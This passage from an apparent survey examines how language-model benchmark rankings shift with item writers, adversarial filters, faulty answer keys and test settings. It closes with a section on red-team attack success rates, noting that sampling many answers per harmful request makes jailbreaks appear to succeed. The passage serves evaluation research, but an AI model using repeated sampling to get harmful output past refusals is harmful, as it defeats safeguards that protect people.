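In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger crossed experiment. It covered computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, in nine variants that differed in subject, language or use of images. Six models wrote items for each variant and ten answered them, except in English computer science, which had eight writers and twelve test takers. The writers produced 16,669 items, of which 14,893 passed the quality checks. Software scored about 78% of the answers to these items by matching them to the answer key, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the rest.

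Overall, models did about as well on their own family's items as on other families'. The paper gives detailed figures for English computer science. The adjusted column below, calculated from the paper's difficulty figures, roughly corrects for how hard each family's items were for the whole panel.

| Family | Own items minus others' (points) | Adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.1 |
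| Gemini | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −6.1 |

Zheng and colleagues caution that a model family can seem biased against itself because it writes harder items. Harder items account for Qwen's negative figure but only a third of Claude's. The other seven adjusted gaps are small enough to be due to chance, since each family's accuracy on its own items has a standard error of one to two points. Scores also averaged 85% to 91% on each writer's items, which left limited room for an advantage to show.

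Rankings could still depend on who wrote the items. Zheng and colleagues compared the ranking from each writer's items with a reference ranking, and agreement varied sharply from one variant to another. They link weak agreement to ambiguous items and to items that separated the models poorly. Some of the disagreement could also come from the reference ranking, which was sometimes a consensus of the generated tests.

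### Explaining the different results

The self-bias in BenchBench was much smaller than in the translation study. One likely reason is that no model in BenchBench graded a test it had written, and most answers needed no judgement. In the translation study, taking the grading away from the model that wrote the items reduced Claude's bias by 83% and Gemini's by 52%, but GPT's by only 19%.

Language probably matters too, and BenchBench used only English and Chinese. Xu and colleagues found little bias when their models wrote in English. When the models translated from Chinese, each still scored itself highest, but by less than 0.05 on the six-point scale. Nearly all the translations were excellent, so the models had little room to favour themselves.

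Some of the language effect may come from poor grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* argues that models favour their own answers mainly on tasks they can't judge well, such as translation into a language they barely know. The translation results only partly fit this explanation. On human-written texts, the three models favoured themselves by 0.30 to 0.44 of a rank when grading translations into English, but by at most 0.11 for translations into Bemba and Aymara.

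The third difference is that Zheng and colleagues filtered the items, discarding between 3.5% and 14.1% of each writer's, including those with wrong answer keys. Yuan and colleagues traced most self-bias to wrong keys, so removing these items should reduce it.

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used all three of these safeguards in *You Really Didn't Get That?* and still found large effects. Eight models wrote multiple-choice questions about what sarcastic or playful Chinese social media comments meant in context. People then removed faulty questions, repaired others and confirmed the answers, leaving 4,735 items. The expected scores below come from applying the calculation in the invented example to the published results, using log-odds to avoid distortion near 0% and 100%.

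| Model | Expected score on own items | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 98% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68% | 32% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 63% | 88% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 82% |

Five of the eight models beat their expected score on their own items by at least 18 points. GPT-5.5 ranked first on its own items and seventh on the rest. Kimi did far worse than expected on its own items and ranked last on them. *The Token Games* (2026) similarly reports that models often failed to solve puzzles they had written themselves.

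Self-bias can therefore occur even with objective scoring, a widely used language and human checks. The difference may be due to the subject matter. A computer science question usually has one defensible answer, but the best interpretation of a sarcastic comment is partly a matter of judgement. The writer's interpretation shapes the question, the answer and the wrong options, and human checkers may accept that interpretation as reasonable. Hong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

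### Leaving out a model's own items

A simple remedy is to exclude each model's own items from its score, as Hong and colleagues do in their main ranking, but the models are then scored on different questions. Llama's score excludes its own items, on which the other models averaged 45%, while Claude's excludes much easier ones, on which the other models averaged 87%. Llama leads Claude by 13 points in the main ranking, but by an average of 10 points on the items by the six other writers, which both models answered.

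*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with the Rasch model. Nineteen models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. Because the Rasch model accounts for each problem's difficulty, skipping the hard problems it wrote doesn't raise a model's score. No model attempts its own problems, so any advantage it would have on them can't affect its solving score, but the scores also don't show whether such an advantage exists.

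## Rankings on items selected for being hard

A model can also shape a benchmark without writing any of it. Leading models now correctly answer almost every item on many older benchmarks, so benchmark makers often use a model to find harder ones. In adversarial filtering, they run a filter model on a pool of finished items and keep only the ones it fails. In model-in-the-loop writing, people write new items while the model answers each one immediately, and the writers have an incentive to make it fail. Both methods tend to lower the filter model's rank, and a strong filter can also scramble the order of the other models.

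### Why the filter model loses ground

Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 items correctly. Both fail the same 200 items, and each also fails 100 that the other gets right.

| Items kept | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70% |
| Those A fails | 300 | 0% | 33% |
| Those B fails | 300 | 33% | 0% |

The models are equally good, but whichever one serves as the filter loses to the other. Starting with a larger pool would not help.

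Some of the filter model's loss is bad luck, because a model's answers vary between runs. If A would pass 100 of its 300 failed items half the time, it would score about 17% on a second attempt at all 300. This rebound can be large. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalysed a benchmark that compares results on tasks with and without added "skills". In the cases where skills seemed to hurt, the average loss was 56.2 points on the trials used to pick those cases, but only 9.9 points on trials held back from the selection. A fair test of a filter therefore reruns the filter model on the items, to separate any lasting disadvantage from bad luck in the first run.

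Model-in-the-loop writing can penalise the model more heavily, because a writer who notices that the model mishandles dates can write ten more questions about them. The finished set may then test that weakness far more often than an ordinary pool of items would.

Both methods also favour faulty items. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 items, and the filter model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. It fails 190 sound items and, unless it gives the same wrong answers as the key, all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty items then rises from 5% of the pool to 21% of the items the filter keeps.

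### Eighteen filters on four datasets

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of filter model matters. They used each of 18 language models, from small versions of BERT to large versions of DeBERTa, as both a filter and a model under test. The items came from MNLI and SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and from Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two multiple-choice sets about everyday situations.

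Their filter was a version of an algorithm called AFLite, which first trains the filter model on a small part of the task's training data and uses it to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then fits many simple classifiers to these numbers, each on a different random subset of the training items, and checks how often they predict the right answer to each test item. It discards the easiest training items and the test items that most classifiers get right, then repeats the process until there is little left to remove. In most cases the first round alone discarded more than half of the test items.

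Stronger filters left harder items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items that remained after the strongest filter, a large DeBERTa model. Random guessing would score about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance.

The order of the models depended on which filter Phang and colleagues used. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters greatly distorted the order. On the other two datasets, the models that did best on the full set still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied from filter to filter. A model usually dropped several places on items filtered by its own base model. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. The researchers trained the evaluated models separately from the filters and averaged over several training runs,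 so bad luck in a single run can't account for these drops.

Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and an item stayed in the dataset if at least three of them agreed. Agreement was high on the items that the filter discarded in its first round, lower on the items that survived, and lower still as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. But if three workers chose one answer and two chose another, a model that gives the minority answer gets no credit. A ranking based on many such items therefore partly measures how often models match narrow majorities.

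### Bias or noise

The ranks may have changed because the filter is biased against some models, or because it brings the scores so close together that their order is due to chance.

Noise probably explains much of the change in rankings on MNLI and SNLI. Under strong filters, nearly all the models scored between 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items remained and the models' errors were independent, two models whose true scores differed by one point would be ranked in the wrong order about a third of the time. With 10,000 items and scores near 90%, that would happen about 1% of the time.

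Many of the models were also nearly tied to begin with. The top six were within 1.2 points of each other on the full MNLI set and within 1.3 points on SNLI. On Cosmos QA, where the order held up better, the top six were spread over 10.9 points. Some of the instability that Phang and colleagues found on MNLI would therefore have appeared on any new set of items.

But no model gained a place under its own filter on any of the four datasets, which points to bias. Noise can't explain this, because chance should raise some models and lower others, and should mostly raise those near the bottom.

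Results from model-in-the-loop datasets also suggest bias. Crowdworkers wrote ANLI, a dataset of the same kind as MNLI, in three rounds, trying to fool BERT-Large in the first and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. When Phang and colleagues tested their models on the later rounds, most scored near chance. Only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance. If the items were simply too hard for RoBERTa-Large, it should have scored at chance. Instead, it chose wrong answers more often than guessing would, as it would if people had written the items around its mistakes.

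On AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension set written to fool three models, items written to fool stronger models were harder for all models, but the better models still did relatively well. Only two of the 18 models had been targets for either dataset, so these results give a rough idea of how large the penalty for being a target is.

These models were all small by current standards, and the researchers trained each one on the task before testing it. Current models usually take a benchmark without such training, which could make their weaknesses more or less alike. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filter models to spread the penalty across more models. That would take more computation, and it would not remove the preference for items on which people disagree, since every filter they tried favored those items.

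### Filtering out guessable law questions

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used a filter for another purpose, to remove questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Its 11,990 multiple-choice questions came from the exam for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. The wrong options often misstate the law, so a model that knows the law may spot the right one without seeing the question.

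Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each question's four options without the question, in eight random orders, and discarded the question if Haiku chose the right answer at least five times. This would happen by guessing 2.7% of the time. The filter kept 8,128 questions. When shown only the options for these, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% in a later test, so the problem is not limited to one developer's models. Ovcharov checked whether the models had memorised the published exam and found no evidence that this explained their success.

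Ovcharov also tested 13 models on samples of the kept and discarded questions, both with the question hidden and with it shown. Weighting those results by the share of questions kept gives an estimate for the whole exam.

| Model | Hidden, whole exam | Hidden, kept | Shown, whole exam | Shown, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 60.3% | 51.5% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 32.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
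| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% | 20.4% | 64.9% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.8% | 25.7% | 72.5% | 66.8% |
| Nova Pro | 36.5% | 23.2% | 63.1% | 58.0% |

With the question hidden, as it was for filtering, Haiku falls from about third of the 13 models on the whole exam to last on the kept questions. The filter hardly changes the ranking when models can read the question, as in a normal test. Haiku slips from fourth to fifth, half a point behind Nova Pro, and only three of the 78 pairs of models change order (Kendall's tau = 0.92).

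Filtering might also disadvantage models that resemble the filter model. Ovcharov measured how often each of the other 12 models picked the same option as Haiku with the question hidden, and compared this with the gap between the model's hidden-question scores on discarded and kept questions. The correlation was 0.89, but it depended heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered "A" 92% of the time whatever the options were. Without Llama, the correlation was 0.58, and a correlation that high among 11 models would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Ovcharov presents the pattern as a hypothesis, and the study covers only one exam and one filter model. For anyone who needs a clean set of questions, Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different developers and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

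### A filter that could favour its own models

Some safety benchmarks filter in the opposite direction, by keeping requests that models refuse. For *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese benchmark of medical ethics, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 3,350 harmful requests to five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They kept the 1,935 requests that at least two of the models refused, then built longer conversations around them. Any bias from this filter would raise the scores of those five families, because their models tend to recognise the kept requests as harmful.

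To check for this, Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five families with three general models from other families: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 10 the safest.

| Family | Models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside the filter | 3 | 6.17 |

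The filter families averaged about 1.1 points more than the outside models. The difference was not significant in a test that treated each model as one observation (p = 0.30), but a 95% confidence interval from resampling ran from 0.03 to 2.11, which just excludes zero. With only three outside models, both results are weak evidence. The data are compatible with no bias and with a bias of two points, which is large enough to change many ranks.

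Liu and colleagues argue that the filter models' families had no general advantage, since Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than models from other families. They attribute the high scores of Claude and GPT to strong safety training, which is plausible, but a filter could also help some families more than others. They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both filtered the requests and took the final test, scored 9.06, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 9.36. Opus may be the safer model, and it could also benefit from a filter that included another Claude model.

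A separate check compared each family's scores on conversations written by its own models with its scores on conversations written by others. After adjusting for each model's average and each conversation's difficulty, Gemini and Qwen models did about equally well on both. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that a Claude model had written. This is evidence against self-bias in the writing, but it does not test the filter. A sharper test would score each family only on requests that at least two other families had refused.

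### Screening Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam screened questions with images using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions. Exact-answer questions passed only if every model got them wrong, while multiple-choice questions could pass with one model answering correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.

The filter models still scored above zero on the finished exam, which Phan and colleagues attribute to variation between runs. Model A rebounded in the same way in the invented example. A filter model's exam score is therefore a poor guide to how it would have done on equally hard questions chosen without using that model.

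Every filter model had to fail most questions, so the screening probably lowered their scores relative to models that took no part. Four of the six models used on text-only questions came from OpenAI, so its later models could also be at a disadvantage if they share their predecessors' weaknesses. Apparently no one has published a measurement of either effect on the exam's rankings. The screening may also have favoured faulty questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on a corrected version of the exam.

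Researchers could estimate the effect by having experts write new questions in the same subjects, without a filter, and comparing models on questions of matched difficulty. Using the questions that the screening rejected would cost less, but they have the opposite bias, because at least one filter model answered each of them correctly.

### Screening APEX-Accounting

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, screened tasks in groups, one for each simulated company. Accounting experts wrote 599 candidate tasks, such as reconciling two sets of records at the end of a month. Leading models did so well on them that it was hard to tell the models apart. The researchers therefore ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and averaged their scores on each company's 16 hardest tasks. The ten companies with the lowest averages became the private benchmark of 160 tasks,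 and ten tasks from the eleventh became a public practice set.

Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the scores of the filter models and their relatives. They don't believe it determined the order, partly because they averaged over three models from different developers. They also note that Claude Fable 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, ranks first and that GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, ranks third. But these ranks show only that any penalty was too small to keep Fable 5 out of first place. Without the filter, Fable 5's lead might have been larger, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Muse Spark 1.1, which finished second, 1.1 points ahead of it.

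The public tasks offer a rough check, because that company was the easiest of the 11 for the filter models. If the filter penalised particular models, those models should improve most on the public tasks.

| Model | Gain on public tasks (points) | In a filter model's family | Private benchmark | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.8 | Yes | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5 | Yes | 56.4% | 67.9% |
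| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.8 | Yes | 51.5% | 62.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 10.3 | No | 40.8% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | Yes | 32.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.2 | No | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 | No | 42.7% | 44.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 1.0 | No | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | −0.2 | No | 52.6% | 52.4% |

The four models from the same families as the filter models gained an average of 10.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the other five. Muse Spark fell from second place to fourth, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. A filter penalty would produce this pattern, but ten tasks about a single law firm are weak evidence. The tasks may simply suit the Claude and GPT models, and Grok gained almost as much without any link to the filter.

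Benchek and colleagues did not directly test the filter's effect. They could repeat the selection three times, leaving out a different filter model each time, and check whether that model and its successor move up the ranking.

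## Reanalysing existing benchmarks item by item

Some leaderboards publish a record of which items each model got right. Researchers can use these records to rescore thousands of models on any subset of a benchmark's items, or with the items weighted differently, without writing new questions or rerunning the models.

Researchers can use the records to measure how much a ranking depends on which existing items are counted, but not to find out how the models would have done on items that nobody wrote. The records also rarely show why a ranking changed. If two models trade places when a researcher drops 300 items, those items may differ from the rest in topic, wording, format, difficulty and author all at once. Most records don't name the author of each item.

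### Finding items that favour one family

Zheng and Yang (*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, 2026) looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between families of models with equal ability. They then rescored the models on the items with the least DIF and checked which models changed rank.

Their data covered MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a set of short common-sense puzzles about what a sentence refers to. Each benchmark had complete records for 1,823 to 5,000 models. Zheng and Yang used the models' names to sort them into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They also split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. They chose items using the models from one half, ranked the models from the other half on those items, and then swapped the halves. This kept a model's quirks from affecting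 which items it was ranked on.

The next step was to adjust for ability. If each model had only a single ability score, a family that was good at mathematics would seem to have an unfair advantage on every mathematics item. Zheng and Yang therefore described each model's pattern of strengths with between 8 and 128 numbers, which they estimated without using the family names. They then fitted this equation to each item:

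log-odds of a correct answer = model's predicted strength on the item + item's easiness + family effect

The family effect is the advantage or disadvantage that remains after the first two terms, and an item's DIF is the gap between its largest and smallest family effects. Suppose an item's family effect is +0.6 for Qwen and −0.4 for Llama. If the first two terms alone would give a Qwen model and a Llama model each a 50% chance of answering correctly, the family effects change those chances to 65% and 40%.

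Finally, Zheng and Yang grouped the items by topic, where the benchmark had topics, and by up to four levels of difficulty. They kept the half of each group with the least DIF and weighted the groups so that each counted as much as it had in the full benchmark. Halving a benchmark changes some ranks by chance, so they also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same number of items from each group.

### Stable orders and unstable near ties

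The near ties in this table are based on full-benchmark scores and pair models from different families and accounts.

| Benchmark | Tau with full ranking | Near ties | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
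| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

The overall rankings held, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs changing order. But in four of the five benchmarks, near ties reversed far more often on the low-DIF items than on any of the 1,000 random subsets. The reversal rate for MMLU-Pro was close to 50%, as would be expected if the original order of two nearly tied models did not predict their order on the low-DIF items.

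WinoGrande had the lowest tau but no excess reversals. It is the smallest of the five benchmarks, with 1,267 items, and any random half of it reverses about a third of the near ties.

The effect extends to somewhat larger gaps. Among all MMLU-Pro model pairs within five points of each other, including the near ties, 23.6% switched order on the low-DIF items, compared with 4.5% on the random ones.

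Family advantages explain only part of this. In the four affected benchmarks, near ties between two models of the same family also reversed about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random items. A family's advantage should help both of its models, so the low-DIF items must differ from the others in some other way too. The excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for cross-family pairs. An excess of 14.2 to 24.0 points remained when Zheng and Yang also matched the random subsets on discrimination, so lower discrimination doesn't account for the result.

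The size of the effect depends on how ability is estimated. With a second method, the excess fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, though it stayed well above zero on all four benchmarks. DIF is the difference in performance that remains after adjusting for estimated ability, so a poor estimate would cause some real differences in skill to be counted as family advantages.

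The advantages seem to be real patterns. When the accounts were split in half, 31.5% to 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. But no model family gained on every benchmark. On average, switching to the low-DIF items raised Gemma models' scores by 2.0 points on MMLU and lowered them by 0.5 on HellaSwag.

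Zheng and Yang also had two language models compare 250 high-DIF items with 250 similar items, without knowing which were which. The two sets of items did not differ reliably on any of ten content features, such as whether an item involved space or time. The cause of the DIF could be training data, wording or a skill that the adjustment missed. Zheng and Yang therefore don't recommend the low-DIF subsets as fairer benchmarks. Their result still means that a one-point lead may depend on which items a benchmark includes.

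### Extra credit for hard questions

A researcher can also keep every item and change how much each one counts. In the EIP study, Zhang and colleagues did this by giving more credit for harder questions. Their method is based on PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, and uses two linked scores:

model's score ∝ sum over questions it solved of (question's difficulty / number of models that solved it)

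question's difficulty ∝ sum over models that failed it of (model's score / number of questions that model failed)

The calculation alternates between the two formulas until the scores stop changing, and includes a small adjustment to make them do so. Models moved an average of 1.6 places from their ranking by plain accuracy, and none moved more than four. The ten most accurate models moved 1.0 place on average and the ten least accurate moved 2.4. GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Gemini 1.5 Pro but ranked below it, because Gemini did slightly better on the hard ones.

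These changes are improvements only if hard questions should count for more. Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated models, two of which each solved 85 of 100 questions, but the first solved one more hard question and the second one more medium question. They had decided in advance that the first model was better, and EIP ranked it higher. This confirms that the method rewards hard questions, but it isn't independent evidence that it should.

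The Rasch model gave those two models equal scores, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a mistake. If the Rasch model describes the answers correctly, though, a tie is the right result. Take two items whose difficulties differ by 2 on the Rasch scale. For every model:

P(solves only the easier item) / P(solves only the harder item) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4

Under the Rasch model, when a model solves exactly one of two items, it is unlikely to be the harder one. This is equally unlikely for strong and weak models, so solving the harder item instead of the easier one isn't evidence of greater ability. Only the number of correct answers matters for estimating ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of the converse, that if the total score contains all the information about a model's ability, the Rasch model must hold.

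Item response theory supports unequal weights when items differ in discrimination, but the weights should follow discrimination rather than difficulty, because a hard item can discriminate poorly. Evaluators may still value hard questions more, but the response records can't show whether they should.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. EIP agreed with the majority 90% of the time, compared with 63% for a count of how many models failed each question. This supports EIP's ranking of questions by difficulty, but not the amount of credit it gives for each one. The difficulty scores depend on which models are included. When the researchers used only small, only medium-sized or only large models, agreement with people fell to between 39% and 64%.

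EIP gives most weight to the failures of strong models. On one question that fifteen models failed, GPT-4o alone accounted for 33% of the difficulty score, while the seven weakest of those models together accounted for 19%. This weighting makes sense if the question is hard, but if the answer key is wrong, GPT-4o may have been right, and the extra credit goes to models that matched the incorrect key.

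### Hard questions and faulty ones

Truong and colleagues searched for faulty items in nine benchmarks, each with records for 40 to 91 models. They flagged items whose results conflicted with those of most other items. Reviewers, including doctors for the medical questions, checked the 50 most suspect items in each benchmark. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 were faulty.

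Some of these faults came from how someone wrote or copied an item. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses slang to ask for a character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" in the technology business. It tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype, but models that took "bird" literally and wrote about birds scored better. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software probably misread the Thai numeral 7 as 3, which removed the correct answer from the options.

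Truong and colleagues examined 100 GSM8K questions and judged about 30% invalid, nearly always because of faults in the grading program. For one question, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". This kind of fault lowers the rank of a model that usually writes prices with two decimal places, however good it is at arithmetic.

An earlier review of GSM8K found that 88 of 997 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. In a summary of the work by Truong and colleagues, Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards. A model that solves 97% of the other 909 questions would score at least 88% on the full set, even if it failed every faulty question, so removing those questions can't turn a poor score into an excellent one. The jump in rank is therefore plausible if the other models also had high scores, or if the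 revision changed the grading too.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the same statistics can also flag a sound item that tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. Deleting every flagged item without checking it would make the remaining items agree with the existing ranking, even if that ranking was wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026) developed a way to tell hard items from mislabelled ones in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Stronger models should match the answer key more often than weaker ones on a hard item, even if most models fail it, but less often on an item whose key is wrong. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted one curve in which the probability of matching the key rises towards 1 as models get stronger and another in which it falls towards 0, then compared how well the two curves fitted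 the models' results.

Of the 200 items that most clearly followed the falling curve, GPT-5.4 judged 95% to be mislabelled. It combined the opinions of several strong models, so the method and the check on it both depend on strong models usually being right. If those models share a misconception, both could flag a correct answer key as wrong.

Some mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappeared in later benchmarks that borrowed their questions, so one author's mistake can affect several rankings.

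Wrong labels lower some models' scores more than others'. Six of the 114 models were reward models, which score other models' answers, often during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for the other reward models. It ranks high on RewardBench 2, a leaderboard for such models, and the wrong labels raise its score. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but the records alone aren't enough to tell which.

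### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Repairing faulty items shows more directly how much they affected a ranking. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, and its screening may have favoured faulty ones. For *HLE-Verified*, researchers at Alibaba reviewed them all, accepting 668 unchanged, correcting 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. For each corrected question, two teams of experts independently proposed a repair, and another group of experts made the final decision.

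The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only those whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
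| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

After the revision, every score on the full exam was 8 to 12 points higher, but the order stayed the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied. Some gaps narrowed. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Qwen3-Max by 5.1 points before the revision and by 1.8 afterwards.

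On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Scores rose about a quarter as much on the full exam as on the repaired questions, so those questions make up roughly a quarter of the exam, or about 600 at most. Each score on them has a standard error of about 2 points, so GPT-5.2's lead of 2.3 points over Claude Opus 4.6 could be chance.

Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, which could have biased the corrections, but Qwen3-Max's gain was typical of the group. The 689 uncertain questions could change the models' order more.

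### Items that depend on the test settings

A stored record also depends on how the evaluator asked the questions. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 settings. The settings varied the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the method of scoring. Some had the model write its answer, while others compared the probabilities it assigned to the options.

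The ranking under the reference setting had an average tau of only 0.42 with the rankings under the other settings. Gemma4-31B came first in all 12 settings that used either of two simple prompts with lettered options, and Qwen3-14B came first in all six with numbered options. Mixtral-8x7B ranked 11th under the reference setting but first, by three items, in one of the settings that compared probabilities. Some of this variation reflects formatting rather than knowledge, since any answer the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong.

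Parupudi called an item sensitive for a model if the model got it right under some settings and wrong under others. The average item was sensitive for 85% of the models, but the 100 most discriminating items were sensitive for 96%. Across all items, the correlation between sensitivity and discrimination was 0.28. An item that a model fails under every setting counts as stable, so the hardest items are not necessarily the most sensitive. Sensitivity and discrimination are probably linked because items of medium difficulty have the most room both to separate models and to produce results that change with the settings.

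Parupudi also reports that sensitive items account for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbouring models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 4% of the items were stable for both models in an average pair. The other 96% would account for about 96% of the gap even if sensitivity made no difference. Pooling the items from all the pairs gives 99.7%, which suggests that the gap is somewhat concentrated in sensitive items.

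The link with discrimination matters for anyone who shortens a benchmark by keeping its most discriminating items. Changing the settings could put any of four models in first place on the full set. The number of models that could reach first place averaged 5.1 on 100 randomly chosen items and 5.7 on the 100 most discriminating. The difference between 5.1 and 5.7 is imprecise because, with only 12 models, many items tied on discrimination.

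Reanalyses that use records from a single setting can't detect this kind of instability. For example, an item may appear to favour Qwen over Gemma because of the option labels, and the advantage could disappear if the evaluator replaced numbers with letters.

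## Red-team results and who made the attacks

Models on a benchmark usually answer the same questions. In red teaming, attackers often write new prompts for each model and revise them after every refusal, so two models may face quite different tests. The same model's attack success rate can vary with how skilled the attackers are, which harmful requests they start from, how many times they try, and who decides whether an answer is harmful.

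### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the survival of future patients. That probability is well defined only if researchers state what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and what resources they have.

Two rates can support a claim that one system is safer if they meet two conditions. The first, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities would bear on the claim. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its own probability accurately. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails the first condition, however many patients took part.

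The paper's main example of such a failure compares two attack methods. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their own method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. But they collected 392 answers to each harmful request for their own method and judged the most promising one, while they collected only one answer per request for the older method. If each try has a 1% chance of working, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 tries will work.

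Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition achieves alone by sending 160 undisguised harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues (2024), who wrote the requests, had reported a success rate of 88% on the same model for the best of 17 attack methods, also with about 50 tries but with a different grader.

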